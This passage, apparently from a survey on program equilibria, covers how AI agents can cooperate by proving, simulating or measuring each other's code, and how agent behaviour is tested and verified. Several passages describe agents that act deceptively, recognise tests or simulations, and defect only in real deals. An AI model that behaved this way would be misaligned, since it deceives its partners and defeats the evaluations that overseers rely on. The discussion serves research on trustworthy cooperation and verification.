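Critch and colleagues also define CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its partner defects. The argument used for DupocBot, applied to "both copies defect", shows that two CupodBots with large budgets prove each other's defection and therefore defect. This happens even though CupodBot seems kinder than DupocBot, since it never defects against a cooperator. Critch and colleagues conclude that institutions about to reveal their inner workings should consider first switching from a policy like CupodBot's to one like DupocBot's.

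Critch (2016) argues in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that a DupocBot could not do better by defecting once its partner has settled on cooperation, because no program can get this outcome. A program with that last step would be a different program, its partner would read the step too, and no proof of its cooperation would exist.

### Proofs of limited length

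No real program can search through proofs of every length. Critch therefore proved a version of Löb's theorem for limited proofs, which appeared in a journal in 2019. Let □ₙφ mean that φ has a proof of at most *n* characters. Let *p*(*k*) be a statement about the budget *k*, such as "two DupocBots with budget *k* cooperate", and let *f* be a computable function that gives a proof length for each *k*. If

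⊢ for all *k*, □_{*f*(*k*)} *p*(*k*) → *p*(*k*)

and *f* grows fast enough, then there is some threshold *K* such that

⊢ for all *k* > *K*, *p*(*k*).

The growth condition depends on how much longer a proof becomes when the system verifies it internally. If the length grows only in proportion to the original proof's, *f*(*k*) must eventually exceed every constant multiple of log *k*. The logarithm appears because a single proof of fixed length covers all budgets above the threshold, and applying it to a particular budget *k* mainly requires writing *k*, which takes about log *k* digits. DupocBot's condition has *f*(*k*) = *k*, which easily grows fast enough, since doubling the budget doubles the space available for the proof but adds only one binary digit to it.

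Critch extends the result to programs that are not copies. A program is fair if it cooperates whenever there is a proof, within a certain limit, that its partner cooperates. The limit is the program's budget plus an allowance that increases with the length of the partner's code. If the allowance increases fast enough, any two fair programs cooperate once their budgets are large enough, even if the budgets differ and different people wrote the programs. Strangers would then have to agree on a principle and a way of writing proofs, but not on the exact code.

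Nobody yet knows how large the budget has to be. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, lists this as an open problem and asks for a formula with explicit constants, which would let an engineer calculate a sufficient budget.

### PrudentBot

DupocBot gets 2 from CooperateBot when it could get 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a fault. They point out that one could call a cold virus an unconditional cooperator because it doesn't mutate into something worse, but nobody feels obliged to repay it by spreading it. Their alternative, PrudentBot, cooperates only if it can prove that its partner cooperates with PrudentBot and defects against DefectBot.

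PrudentBot needs PA+1, which is PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent, to prove that its partner defects against DefectBot. DupocBot, for example, defects against DefectBot because it finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates, so PrudentBot has to prove that no such proof exists. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove everything, including that DefectBot cooperates. PrudentBot must therefore rely on PA's consistency, which PA itself cannot prove.

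With unlimited proofs, PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with DupocBot, defects against CooperateBot, and never cooperates with a defector. An agent that cooperates with everyone out of benevolence would therefore get −1 against PrudentBot, which would get 3. PrudentBot is trustworthy only toward partners that would refuse to cooperate with a defector.

DupocBot and PrudentBot are both what Barasz and colleagues call modal agents. A modal agent's action depends only on what it can prove about how its partner acts toward it and toward certain simpler programs. The outcome between two modal agents depends on their logical rules, not on how their code is written, and an algorithm can calculate it. CliqueBot is not a modal agent, because it can treat two programs differently even if they always act alike.

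PrudentBot's test of how its partner treats DefectBot is hard to avoid. Barasz and colleagues prove that if a modal agent's choice depends only on how its partner treats it, and it provably cooperates with DupocBot, then it also cooperates with CooperateBot. They also show that no program does best against every partner, because for any program X, someone can write a partner that cooperates with every program except X. One of their example partners cooperates only with programs that it can prove cooperate with DefectBot, so it defects against programs that pass PrudentBot's test.

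### What the proof assistant settled

Critch and colleagues listed ten open problems, including what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot. The two programs look like mirror images, which suggests that they should take opposite actions, but a proof system might not treat the symbols for "cooperate" and "defect" alike.

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) solved the problem by building a symmetric proof system. The system is PA with two extra constants, one for each action, and an axiom that one constant equals 0 and the other equals 1, without specifying which. Swapping the two constants throughout a valid proof gives another valid proof of the same length, measured in symbols.

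CupodBot's code is DupocBot's code with cooperation and defection swapped, so when the two meet, their proof searches either both succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, DupocBot would have proved that CupodBot cooperates when it in fact defects, which is impossible if the proof system is sound. Both searches therefore fail, whatever the budget, and each program takes its default action. DupocBot defects and gets 3, while CupodBot cooperates and gets −1.

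Duclaux and colleagues also corrected a mistake by Critch and colleagues, who had proposed a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my partner defects" and stated that it cooperates with CooperateBot. That statement is automatically true if the program does not cooperate, so a proof that the program defects would be enough to make it defect. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists for large budgets. The program therefore defects against everyone, including CooperateBot, although its rule was meant to guard against exploitation.

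Mistakes like this are a good reason to have a computer check the reasoning. Duclaux and colleagues wrote their theory in Lean, a language for proofs that a small program called the kernel verifies step by step. The formalization has about 159,000 lines and 11,000 theorems and lemmas, and took about two months. AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the code, but the kernel checks every proof regardless of who wrote it. People still have to read the ten basic definitions and judge whether they express what they should.

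About 96,000 of the lines support the single step that the system can verify its own proofs with a limited amount of work. Critch and colleagues had assumed that the work is proportional to the length of the proof. Duclaux and colleagues proved a weaker bound, a polynomial of degree 16, and showed that it is enough for DupocBot to cooperate with itself.

### Equilibria among eight programs

To see which programs players would choose, Duclaux and colleagues worked out the outcomes among eight programs with the payoffs used here. Four of them are CooperateBot, DefectBot, DupocBot and CupodBot. The others simulate their partner against test programs:

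- TitForTatBot copies what its partner does to CooperateBot.
- DBot does the opposite of what its partner does to DefectBot.
- OBot cooperates only with partners that cooperate with both CooperateBot and DefectBot.
- EBot defects against partners that cooperate with DefectBot, and cooperates with the rest if they pass at least one of two further tests.

If each player can choose a program at random with fixed probabilities, the game has infinitely many equilibria, all of which are mixtures of 21 extreme equilibria. The equilibria form three separate groups, called components.

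| Extreme equilibria | Chance that both cooperate | Payoff to each player | Programs used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 2 | DupocBot, alone or with CooperateBot, TitForTatBot or both |
| 1 | 11/18 | 3/2 | CooperateBot (probability 1/2), OBot (1/3) and EBot (1/6) |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | DefectBot, alone or with OBot |

Every fully cooperative equilibrium includes DupocBot, because DupocBot deters defection. Suppose a player submits DupocBot with probability *d* and CooperateBot otherwise. Submitting DupocBot against this player earns 2. Submitting DefectBot earns 3 against CooperateBot and 0 against DupocBot, or 3(1 − *d*) on average, which is more than 2 if *d* is below 1/3. TitForTatBot also punishes DefectBot, so a mixture that includes it can deter defection with a lower probability of DupocBot. The smallest probability of DupocBot in any fully cooperative equilibrium is 1/9.

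### When a search fails

The results for the eight programs depend on an assumption about two pairings, DupocBot with DBot and DupocBot with EBot. DBot does the opposite of what DupocBot does against DefectBot, which is defect, so DBot cooperates with DupocBot. DupocBot should then cooperate too, if it can prove within its budget that DBot cooperates. But DBot cooperates only because DupocBot's search for a proof that DefectBot cooperates fails, so DupocBot's proof about DBot has to show that this search finds nothing.

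Presenting the proof that a search finds is enough to show that the search succeeds, but showing that a search fails requires ruling out every text within the budget. Duclaux and colleagues show that this can take a proof longer than the budget. They consider a program that searches, with budget *k*, for a proof that it defects against a copy of itself. The program cooperates if it finds one and defects if it doesn't.

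If the search found a proof that the program defects, the program would cooperate, making the proved statement false. So the search must fail, and the program defects. Any proof of this defection must be longer than the search's budget of *k* symbols, because the search would have found any proof within its budget. So when a search with budget *k* fails, there isn't always a proof of at most *k* symbols of what the program does as a result.

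This leaves open the case of DupocBot and DBot, where the required proof might still fit within DupocBot's budget. Whether it does depends on an open question in logic. For any fixed length *n*, the system can prove that no proof of up to *n* symbols ends in a contradiction. Logicians know that the length of such a proof is at least *n* to some small positive power, but not whether about *n* symbols are enough. If the required proof is too long, DupocBot defects and gets 3 while DBot gets −1. If it fits, both cooperate. DupocBot's pairing with EBot has the same two possible outcomes.

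In a larger set of twelve programs, this question leaves 9 of the 78 pairings undecided. Duclaux and colleagues also constructed a version of PrudentBot with a single limit on proof length, but whether it cooperates with itself or with DupocBot depends on the same kind of proof. Barasz and colleagues had expected all their theorems to carry over to length-limited proofs with the right parameters. Allowing much longer proofs in PrudentBot's test against DefectBot would probably restore cooperation, but the search would take even longer.

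The table above assumes the undecided proofs do not fit. If they do, the three original groups of equilibria remain and two more appear, both with partial cooperation.

### Mutual defection remains an equilibrium

If both players submit DefectBot, neither gains by switching programs, so reading each other's code makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. Unequal outcomes can also be equilibria. Suppose A's program cooperates half the time and defects half the time against one specific program, and always defects against any other. B submits that specific program, which cooperates with A's exact program and defects against all others. A then averages 2.5 and B averages 0.5. Either player would get at most 0 by switching, so the pair is an equilibrium, even though B does much worse than if both always cooperated.

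The argument for expecting cooperation is that mutual defection is fragile. In a population of DefectBots with a small share *s* of DupocBots, a DefectBot always gets 0, while a DupocBot gets 0 from DefectBots and 2 from other DupocBots, for an average of 2*s*. DupocBots therefore do better however few they are, though only slightly when they are rare. Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations of the eight programs in which a program's share grows when it earns more than the average. All 1,000 random starting populations ended in full cooperation, and DupocBot survived in every one.

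The choice of programs affects this result. When Duclaux and colleagues added two hostile programs, full cooperation emerged from 97.5% of starting populations instead of all of them. One of the added programs cooperates with everyone except DupocBot. DefectBot scores 3 against it, and DupocBot scores 0. With the original eight programs and the opposite assumption about the undecided proofs, full cooperation emerged from 95.9% of starting populations.

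This is encouraging for developers who gradually replace programs that do badly. It is less useful to two agents that meet once, because their owners have already chosen the programs. The eight-program library also contains nothing like the demanding program that averages 2.5. Barasz and colleagues acknowledge that in games with several good outcomes, players using programs like theirs face a bargaining problem they have no way to resolve.

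### Searches too long to run

Critch and colleagues describe a search that goes through texts in alphabetical order, using 100 printable characters. There are 10¹⁰⁰ texts of 50 characters, and a useful proof would be far longer. Because running the searches is impractical, Duclaux and colleagues established their outcomes by proving what the programs would do.

But the theorems don't depend on the order of the search. Critch and colleagues point out that if both DupocBots try the proof of their mutual cooperation first, they finish in a fraction of a second. An agent could also send a proof along with its code, since a computer can check a proof in time roughly proportional to its length. The agent that wants cooperation would then do the work of finding the proof, and a partner with complicated code would have a reason to simplify it. AI agents wrote most of the Lean formalization, which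 suggests that finding such proofs is becoming easier.

This reply works well for partners that provably cooperate. It doesn't help DupocBot decide to defect, because the program must finish the whole search before concluding that no proof exists. A time limit would fix that, but the proof of cooperation would then have to show that the partner finds its proof in time. Critch and colleagues conjectured in 2022 that two DupocBots using a better search method could run and cooperate on an ordinary computer, and left the implementation as an open problem.

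### Agents that are not short programs

DupocBot is a few lines long, but a language model's behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers, and nobody can currently prove from those numbers that the model will cooperate. Barasz and colleagues asked whether their results imply that intelligent agents will cooperate in a single Prisoner's Dilemma, and answered "no, not yet".

One reply is that the reasoning need not be formal proof. Critch and colleagues argue that the results need only a way of deriving beliefs from other beliefs, a language rich enough to describe computations, and the ability to reason about derivations and the resources they require. They expect very general reasoners to have these abilities. The theorems also hold under some uncertainty. If two programs each cooperate with probability *q* after proving that the other cooperates with at least that probability, they both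 cooperate with probability at least 2*q* − 1, which is 90% when *q* = 0.95. But each program still needs a sound proof about that probability, which a language model's informal judgement about another model does not provide.

A more practical reply is that the model can write a short program and let that program decide. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025), language models played by submitting programs that could read each other's code. The models reached approximate program equilibria. Some of their programs were cooperative and others were deceptive. A deceptive program is less dangerous if its partner requires a proof, because misleading comments and variable names do not affect what anyone can prove about the code.

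Delegation works only if the short program controls the action that matters. In a data sale, the seller's program could hold the file and release it when the payment arrives, and a buyer could prove that it will. The program could not ensure that the seller never resells the data, since the seller may have copies on systems it doesn't control.

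## Cooperation with partial knowledge of the other program

An agent that cannot prove how its partner will act can still run the partner's program, test it, or measure how similar it is to the agent's own program. These methods can support cooperation only if an owner who makes their agent less cooperative runs a real risk that the partner will cooperate less in response.

### Running the partner's program

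A simple way to use a partner's program is to run it and copy what it does. In *49*, an episode of a podcast on AI safety (Filan, 2026), the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld explained that this works if only one side does it. If A publishes a program that copies B's move, B does best by cooperating. But if both sides publish such programs, A's program runs B's, which runs A's, and so on, so neither ever produces a move.

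Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed a repair that adds one line to the program:

1. With probability ε, cooperate.
2. Otherwise, run the partner's program against this one and copy its move.

Suppose both players submit this program, which Oesterheld calls ε-grounded FairBot. Each run ends the chain with probability ε and otherwise starts one more run. The average number of runs *m* therefore satisfies *m* = 1 + (1 − ε)*m*, which gives *m* = 1/ε. At ε = 0.05, each player's program needs 20 runs on average, and the chance of needing more than 100 is about 0.6%. The last run in the chain cooperates outright, and every earlier run copies the one after it, so both players always cooperate.

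To see whether deviating pays, note that with the payoffs used here, cooperating always costs an agent 1 and its partner's cooperation is always worth 3 to it. Suppose a player submits a different program, which cooperates with FairBot with probability *c*. FairBot then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)*c*, and the deviator expects

3[ε + (1 − ε)*c*] − *c* = 3ε + (2 − 3ε)*c*.

If ε is at most 2/3, this never falls as *c* rises, so the deviator gets at most 2, which it would also get without deviating. At ε = 0.05, a program that always defects gets only 0.15. The limit of 2/3 agrees with the earlier result that an agent's choice must change its partner's probability of cooperating by at least 1/3 for cooperation to be worthwhile. Here, choosing to cooperate raises that probability from ε to 1, which is an increase of at least 1/3 when ε is at most 2/3.

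FairBot can be exploited, unlike DupocBot, which cooperates only after proving that its partner will. Against a partner that always defects, FairBot loses ε on average. Cutting ε from 0.05 to 0.01 reduces this loss but raises the average number of runs from 20 to 100, which could be expensive if each run is a long session with a language model.

FairBot doesn't need to understand its partner. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that FairBot is easy to write and works even against a large neural network that nobody can interpret. But it needs a copy of the partner that it can run. Few companies would give a competitor the weights of a commercial model, so the two sides would probably need to run the programs on a machine that both trust.

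FairBot also cooperates with programs that rely on proofs. Oesterheld (2022) shows this for DupocBot in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, again using Löb's theorem. If there is a proof that FairBot cooperates, DupocBot finds it and cooperates. FairBot then cooperates too, whether it does so outright or by copying DupocBot. So if FairBot's cooperation is provable, FairBot cooperates, and by Löb's theorem it follows that its cooperation is provable.

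PrudentBot also requires its partner to defect against DefectBot. FairBot cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε, so PrudentBot needs a small change. If it accepts partners that defect against DefectBot at least 95% of the time, it will cooperate with FairBot when ε is at most 0.05. Two companies could therefore choose different methods without consulting each other, and their agents would still cooperate.

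### Three or more agents

Simulation becomes harder to control with more agents. If each of three agents simulates both of the others with probability 1 − ε, each run starts 2(1 − ε) new runs on average. At ε = 0.05 this is 1.9, so the expected number of runs nearly doubles at each level and the simulation may never end. It is certain to end only if ε is at least 1/2.

An agent could instead simulate one of the others at random, but it might then punish the wrong one. Cooper and colleagues give an example with agents A, B and C. B and C can each either give all three agents 3 units or take 8 for themselves. A can do nothing, move 3 units from B to C, or move 3 from C to B. If B and C cooperate and A does nothing, everyone gets 6. B gains 5 by defecting, and each of the other agents can reduce B's payoff by only 3, so deterring B requires C to defect in response and A to move 3 units from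 B to C. But if A simulates B and sees it defect, A can't tell whether B defected first or is punishing C for a defection that B saw in its own simulation.

Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers. Each program counts how many numbers come before the first one below ε. If the count is zero, the program acts immediately. Otherwise it simulates every program, including itself, on copies of the sequence with some of the first numbers removed. The simulated programs get lower counts, so the simulations must end. The counts work like round numbers in a repeated game, so each program can check who defected first in the earlier rounds.

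These programs can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each player more than the lowest payoff the others could force on it. Programs like CliqueBot can sustain almost exactly the same outcomes by comparing source code, but they require identical texts. Cooper and colleagues prove that without shared random numbers, no programs that rely on simulation can sustain all of these outcomes in every game. Private random numbers are enough in games where each player's action adds a fixed amount to everyone's payoff, whatever the others do. The Prisoner's Dilemma used here and the example with A, B and C are both such games.

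### When only one side can simulate

Kovařík and colleagues study games in which one player can give up some payoff to simulate the other and then makes whatever move is best for itself. Simulation doesn't lead to cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because a player who knows the other's move still does better by defecting. It helped A in the earlier example only because A had committed to copying the simulated move.

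One-sided deals are more promising. Suppose a buyer gains 2 if the seller honours the deal and loses 1 if it cheats, while the seller gains 2 by honouring the deal and 3 by cheating. Without a deal, both get 0. The buyer can pay *k* to simulate the seller and see what it will do. The seller can't always be honest in equilibrium, because the buyer would stop paying for simulations and the seller would then gain by cheating.

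There is, however, an equilibrium in which the seller is honest with some probability *p*. Relying on the seller without simulating is worth 3*p* − 1 to the buyer, and simulating is worth 2*p* − *k*. The buyer is willing to do either when *p* = 1 − *k*. If the buyer simulates with probability *s*, the seller gets 2 from honesty and 3(1 − *s*) from cheating, which are equal when *s* = 1/3. With *k* = 0.05, the seller is honest 95% of the time and the buyer simulates in one deal out of three. The seller gets 2 and the buyer gets 1.85. Without simulation, the buyer would expect to be cheated and both would get 0. The equilibrium exists as long as *k* is at most 2/3.

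### Watching a joint simulation

Two agents could also watch the same simulation of their meeting before they act. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) shows that a single simulation does not produce cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. After watching it, the agents know that their own meeting is real and that nobody will react to what they do next, so both defect.

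The result changes if the simulated agents also watch a simulation before acting, as do the agents in that simulation, and so on. Each time, the device has a fixed chance, say 1%, of not running another simulation, so the chain eventually ends. When an agent acts, it knows how many simulations are below it but not whether it is in one itself. In this example, the chance that its meeting is the real one is also 1%.

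Suppose both agents cooperate unless they have seen a defection in some simulation below them. An agent that defects gets 3 if its meeting is real. If the meeting is simulated, the agents watching it defect, as do all those above them, and the real payoff is 0. Defecting therefore yields an average payoff of 0.03, compared with 2 for cooperating. In general, if the chance of refusal is *r*, defecting yields 3*r* on average, so cooperation is stable when *r* is at most 2/3, the same limit as for ε.

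Kovarik and colleagues prove that this arrangement is equivalent to repeating the game with a 99% chance of another round each time. It therefore has the bad equilibria of repeated games as well as the good ones. One bad equilibrium is mutual defection. In another, one agent must accept being exploited whenever the number of simulations below it is divisible by ten. Kovarik and colleagues expect owners to avoid the worst of these, because the device works only if every owner agrees to delegate to an agent that it can simulate. An owner who expected to do worse with the device than without it would presumably refuse.

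All of this requires simulations that the agents cannot tell from reality. Kovarik and colleagues discuss the objection that a capable agent could always expose a simulation by running some randomly chosen experiment, such as requesting a newly published document from an outside server. An agent that could recognise the real meeting would cooperate in every simulation and then defect, and it could exploit FairBot in the same way.

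### Cooperation based on similarity

To cooperate, agents may need to know much less about each other than simulation reveals. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2022) models a game in which each agent's owner submits a policy, a rule for choosing a move. Each policy then receives a single number that measures how differently the two policies make the decision at hand. A mediator might supply this number, or the agents might infer their similarity from knowing that the same code produced both.

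In the simplest example, each owner chooses a threshold for its policy, which cooperates if the measured difference is at most that threshold. The measured difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random error between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each policy. With thresholds of 1/2 and 3/4, the gap is 1/4, so the first policy cooperates if its error is at most 1/4 and the second if its error is at most 1/2.

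If both owners choose a threshold of 1, both policies always cooperate. Suppose one owner lowers its threshold to 1 − *x*, with *x* no more than 1/2, so that its policy will defect more often. This also makes the policies differ by *x*. The owner's policy now cooperates with probability 1 − 2*x* and the partner's with probability 1 − *x*, so the owner expects

3(1 − *x*) − (1 − 2*x*) = 2 − *x*.

It has lost *x* by deviating. Thresholds lower than this or above 1 are also worse for it. But any threshold between 0 and 1 is an equilibrium if both owners choose it. If both choose 1/2, for example, each policy cooperates half the time and each owner gets 1. So the owners still need a way to settle on the best threshold.

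The possible equilibria depend heavily on the measure of similarity. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues prove that almost any outcome can be an equilibrium under some measure, provided that each player gets at least the lowest payoff the other could hold it to. The measure needs only two values, "similar" and "different". But a measure can be designed to favour one side. One such measure would sustain an equilibrium in which A always cooperates and B cooperates only two-thirds of the time, for a payoff of 1 to A and about 2.33 to B.

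They also identify three conditions that rule out such unfair results in symmetric games where, as here, each player's action contributes separately to the payoffs:

- No policy measures as closer to a given policy than an exact copy of it does.
- The measure treats the two players alike.
- A player can look as different as possible from its partner while making any move it likes, so a high reading reveals nothing about the move.

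Under these conditions, any equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on gives both players the same payoff, because a player who was getting less could do better by submitting a copy of the other player's policy.

The measure must also be relevant to the decision at hand. Two agents can have identical weights while only one has an instruction to defect. A measure that compared only weights would show no difference between them, so an owner could add the instruction without changing how the other agent responds.

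Experiments with small neural networks suggest that agents can learn this kind of cooperation, but only with help. The experiments used a more complex version of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual defection gives each player −5 and mutual cooperation −1. Two networks trained in turn, each to do as well as it could against the other. In all 26 runs, players that started from random networks generally ended in mutual defection. A policy that cooperates only with similar policies helps little until the partner has one too.

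The researchers then tried training each network beforehand to do well against copies of itself and against random networks. With this preparation, 26 of 28 runs ended in partial cooperation. The average payoff over all 28 was about −2.77, a little over halfway from defection to cooperation. The networks cooperated almost fully right after the preparation, but part of that cooperation quickly disappeared when they trained against each other.

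### When a change of behaviour is undetectable

Duclaux and colleagues offer a general model of partial knowledge. Each program receives a belief that assigns a probability to every program the other player might have submitted. A rule called a transparency map determines which belief a program receives for each possible partner. If the belief is always certain and correct, the programs are fully transparent. If it is the same for every partner, the programs receive no information about each other, and the players are in effect back in the original game.

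Their main theorem applies when both players have undetectable deviations. A player has these if, whatever program it submits and whatever belief that program receives, the player could switch to another program that makes any chosen move and looks the same to the partner. The equilibria in which each player submits a single program then produce exactly the same outcomes as the original game's equilibria in which neither player randomises. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection.

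Suppose there were an equilibrium in which both players cooperate. One player could substitute a program that defects but looks the same. The partner would receive the same belief as before, so it would still cooperate, and the deviator would get 3 instead of 2. The original pair of programs was therefore not an equilibrium. Conversely, any equilibrium of the original game remains an equilibrium, because each player can submit a program that ignores its partner and makes the equilibrium move.

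The theorem implies that what an agent knows about its partner matters more than how much it knows. One reliable fact about the partner's decisive move can be more useful than knowing its manufacturer, model family and most of its code, because none of these supports cooperation if the partner's owner can change that move without changing what the agent sees.

### Testing a partner as a black box

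A black-box test shows what a program does on certain inputs, but not how it works. As Duclaux and colleagues note, a partner can change its behaviour on every input outside the test set without being detected. Tests can therefore deter defection only if the partner cannot tell real inputs from test inputs. Researchers have the same worry about AI systems that recognise when they are being evaluated.

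A test can work without being perfectly disguised as a real deal. Suppose an agent tests its partner once and copies the result. The partner defects whenever it notices some cue, such as an unusually large payment, which appears in a share *a* of real deals and a share *b* of tests. With the payoffs used here, defecting on the cue gains the partner an average of *a* but loses it 3*b*, because the agent cooperates less often. The partner therefore benefits only if the cue is more than three times as common in real deals as in tests.

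More tests help only if the cue sometimes appears in them. Suppose it appears in every real deal but only 1% of tests, and the agent defects if the partner fails even one test. Then 41 tests are enough to make defecting on the cue unprofitable. A buyer could hide its tests among ordinary purchases by placing real orders with real payments. The buyer can afford this for small orders, but a seller planning to cheat on a very large order could wait for it.

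Oesterheld's FairBot avoids the problem in theory because the simulated partner receives exactly the same input as the real one, so any cue is equally common in simulated and real interactions.

### How much transparency cooperation needs

The theorem shows when partial information is useless, but not how much useful information is enough. Duclaux and colleagues studied this by computer, using the eight toy programs from their work on full transparency. Each program now has a caution level between 0 and 1. It works out which possible partners it would cooperate with, adds up their probabilities, and cooperates if the total is at least its caution level. If the total is 0.7, for example, the program cooperates at caution level 0.6 but defects at 0.8. Even DupocBot can therefore be exploited, because its partner may turn out to be one of the less likely programs.

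The beliefs put more probability on programs that resemble the real partner. Two programs are similar under behavioural signals if they make the same moves against most of the eight programs, and under syntactic signals if their code has a similar structure. Duclaux and colleagues measure transparency as the average share of uncertainty about the partner's identity that a signal removes. Identifying one of eight equally likely programs takes 3 bits of information, or three yes-or-no questions, so a transparency of 0.48 corresponds to about 1.44 bits.

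At caution 0.8 with behavioural signals, every equilibrium at transparency 0.47 is mutual defection. At 0.48, full cooperation becomes an equilibrium, and every simulated population reached it. The table gives the lowest transparency, in steps of 0.01, at which full cooperation is an equilibrium.

| Caution level | Behavioural signals | Syntactic signals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
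| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

More cautious programs need more transparency to cooperate. At caution 1 they need full transparency, because anything less leaves some probability that the other program is DefectBot, and programs such as DupocBot will not cooperate in that case. Cooperation requires less transparency with syntactic signals than with behavioural signals when caution is 0.7 or less, but more when caution is 0.8 or 0.9. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium at every level of transparency.

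These numbers apply only to the eight toy programs. Like the table for full transparency, they are based on the assumption that the undecided proofs do not fit. If those proofs do fit, full cooperation still appears at high transparency, but there is no single threshold. At the higher caution levels, cooperation also appears in some ranges of low transparency, disappears, and then returns as transparency increases.

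The caution rule also makes poor use of the beliefs. Unless transparency is zero, the most probable program in each belief is the partner's real program, because no other program resembles it as closely. A program that acted on the most probable candidate would therefore behave as if it had full information. The thresholds reflect the caution rule as much as transparency, and real agents could need more or less information than the table suggests. The sudden change at 0.48 is still a useful warning to anyone who controls what agents can learn about each other, since a very small increase in information can change the outcome completely.

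### Agents with secrets

Some agents have good reasons to keep part of their information private, and they may not need to reveal everything. As Kovarik and colleagues remark, an agent shouldn't have to share its bank password to show that it has no plans to betray a partner. But sometimes what the agents should do depends on the private information itself.

Suppose a data set is worth 10 to a buyer and costs a seller 1 to supply, and each agent knows only its own figure. If both reveal their figures and split the gain equally, the price is 5.5 and each gains 4.5. If only the buyer reveals its figure, the seller can charge just under 10 and take almost the whole gain of 9. Each side therefore has a reason to hide its figure or lie about it. When the possible gain is smaller, they may fail to agree on a price even though a sale would benefit both.

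DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment games with conditional information disclosure*, extend program equilibrium to agents with private information. An agent's program can decide both how to act and whether to disclose its information based on the other agent's program. In the example, the buyer's program could reveal its figure only if the seller's program will reveal its own and charge the midpoint price.

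This brings back the earlier circularity, since each program discloses only if the other will. One solution is for each program to disclose only to programs it recognises, but this has the same weakness as CliqueBot. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore also build a more flexible version from Oesterheld's simulation method. It halts even with more than two players, and it works when cooperation requires knowing the others' private information. The result is an approximate equilibrium, in which a player could gain at most a small amount by switching programs.

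Under conditional disclosure, the buyer reveals its figure only if the seller does too, but the buyer also needs to know that the seller's figure is true. A seller that reported a cost of 6 instead of 1 would raise the midpoint price from 5.5 to 8 while appearing to keep the agreement.

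## What can be proved about an agent, and what cannot

After a buyer and a seller agree on a specification, the buyer still needs evidence that the seller's program meets it. This evidence ranges from a record of successful tests, the weakest kind in common use, to a mathematical proof that covers every input, the strongest. Nobody can yet produce such a proof for most of what a language model does.

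### What a clean test record shows

Suppose a program fails a fraction *p* of the time and a tester runs *n* independent trials. The chance that all of them succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By convention, the tester rules out any failure rate that would make a clean record less than 5% likely. The highest rate left satisfies

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the upper bound is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. To show that a failure rate is below one in a million, a tester needs about three million trials without a failure, which takes five weeks at one trial per second. One failure in three million trials would raise the bound to about 1.6 in a million.

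If a self-driving car covers a million miles without a failure, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of three failures per million miles. A car that fails once per million miles on average still has a 37% chance of a clean record over that distance. A clean record is therefore weaker evidence than *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) implies when it suggests that the car's failure rate is probably less than one in a million miles.

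The bound also covers only situations like those tested. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that human drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars as they get used to them, and the miles driven before that change would then be a poor guide to later safety. The problem is worse with a dishonest seller, whose program may behave well until a very large order arrives.

Fuzzing is a cleverer way to search for failures than repeating typical cases. A tool generates inputs automatically and adjusts them according to how the program responds. White-box fuzzing also examines the program's internal states and tries to reach parts that earlier inputs missed. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verification methods from 0 to 10 and place these two at levels 4 and 5. They think strong guarantees start at level 8, where a formula shows how much of the program's possible behaviour the tester hasn't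 covered.

### Checking every state and proving the general case

Model checking examines every state a program can reach, rather than a sample. The checker starts from the program's first state and follows every possible event until it finds no new states.

Suppose a seller's program records whether the buyer has paid, whether it has sent the file and whether it has refunded the money, which gives eight possible states. The program sends the file after payment unless it has already refunded the buyer, and it refunds a buyer who has paid if they cancel. The checker finds the sequence pay, send, cancel, refund, which leaves the buyer with both the file and the money. The programmer then allows refunds only before the file is sent. The corrected program can reach four of the eight states, and none of them includes both a sent file and a refund.

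A tester could easily have missed this fault by never cancelling late. But each extra yes-or-no fact doubles the number of possible states, so 30 facts give about a billion states and 300 give about 10⁹⁰. Model checkers can often treat large groups of states together, but a program that serves an unlimited number of buyers has infinitely many states.

Theorem proving deals with such programs by reasoning about an arbitrary order. At the start there are no orders, so no order is both delivered and refunded. A payment doesn't change that. The program sends a file only if the order hasn't been refunded, and refunds an order only if the file hasn't been sent. So the statement stays true after every event, however many buyers there are. For large programs, people used to find thousands of such arguments by hand. According to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), seL4,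 the core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof.

### Proofs about neural networks

A neural network is a long formula with known numbers in it, so it is also possible to prove things about networks. Take a tiny one that decides whether to honour a deal of size *x*, where *x* is between 0 and 1. It has two units,

*h*₁ = max(0, *x*) and *h*₂ = max(0, 2*x* − 1),

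and it honours the deal if *y* = 0.5 + *h*₁ − *h*₂ is positive.

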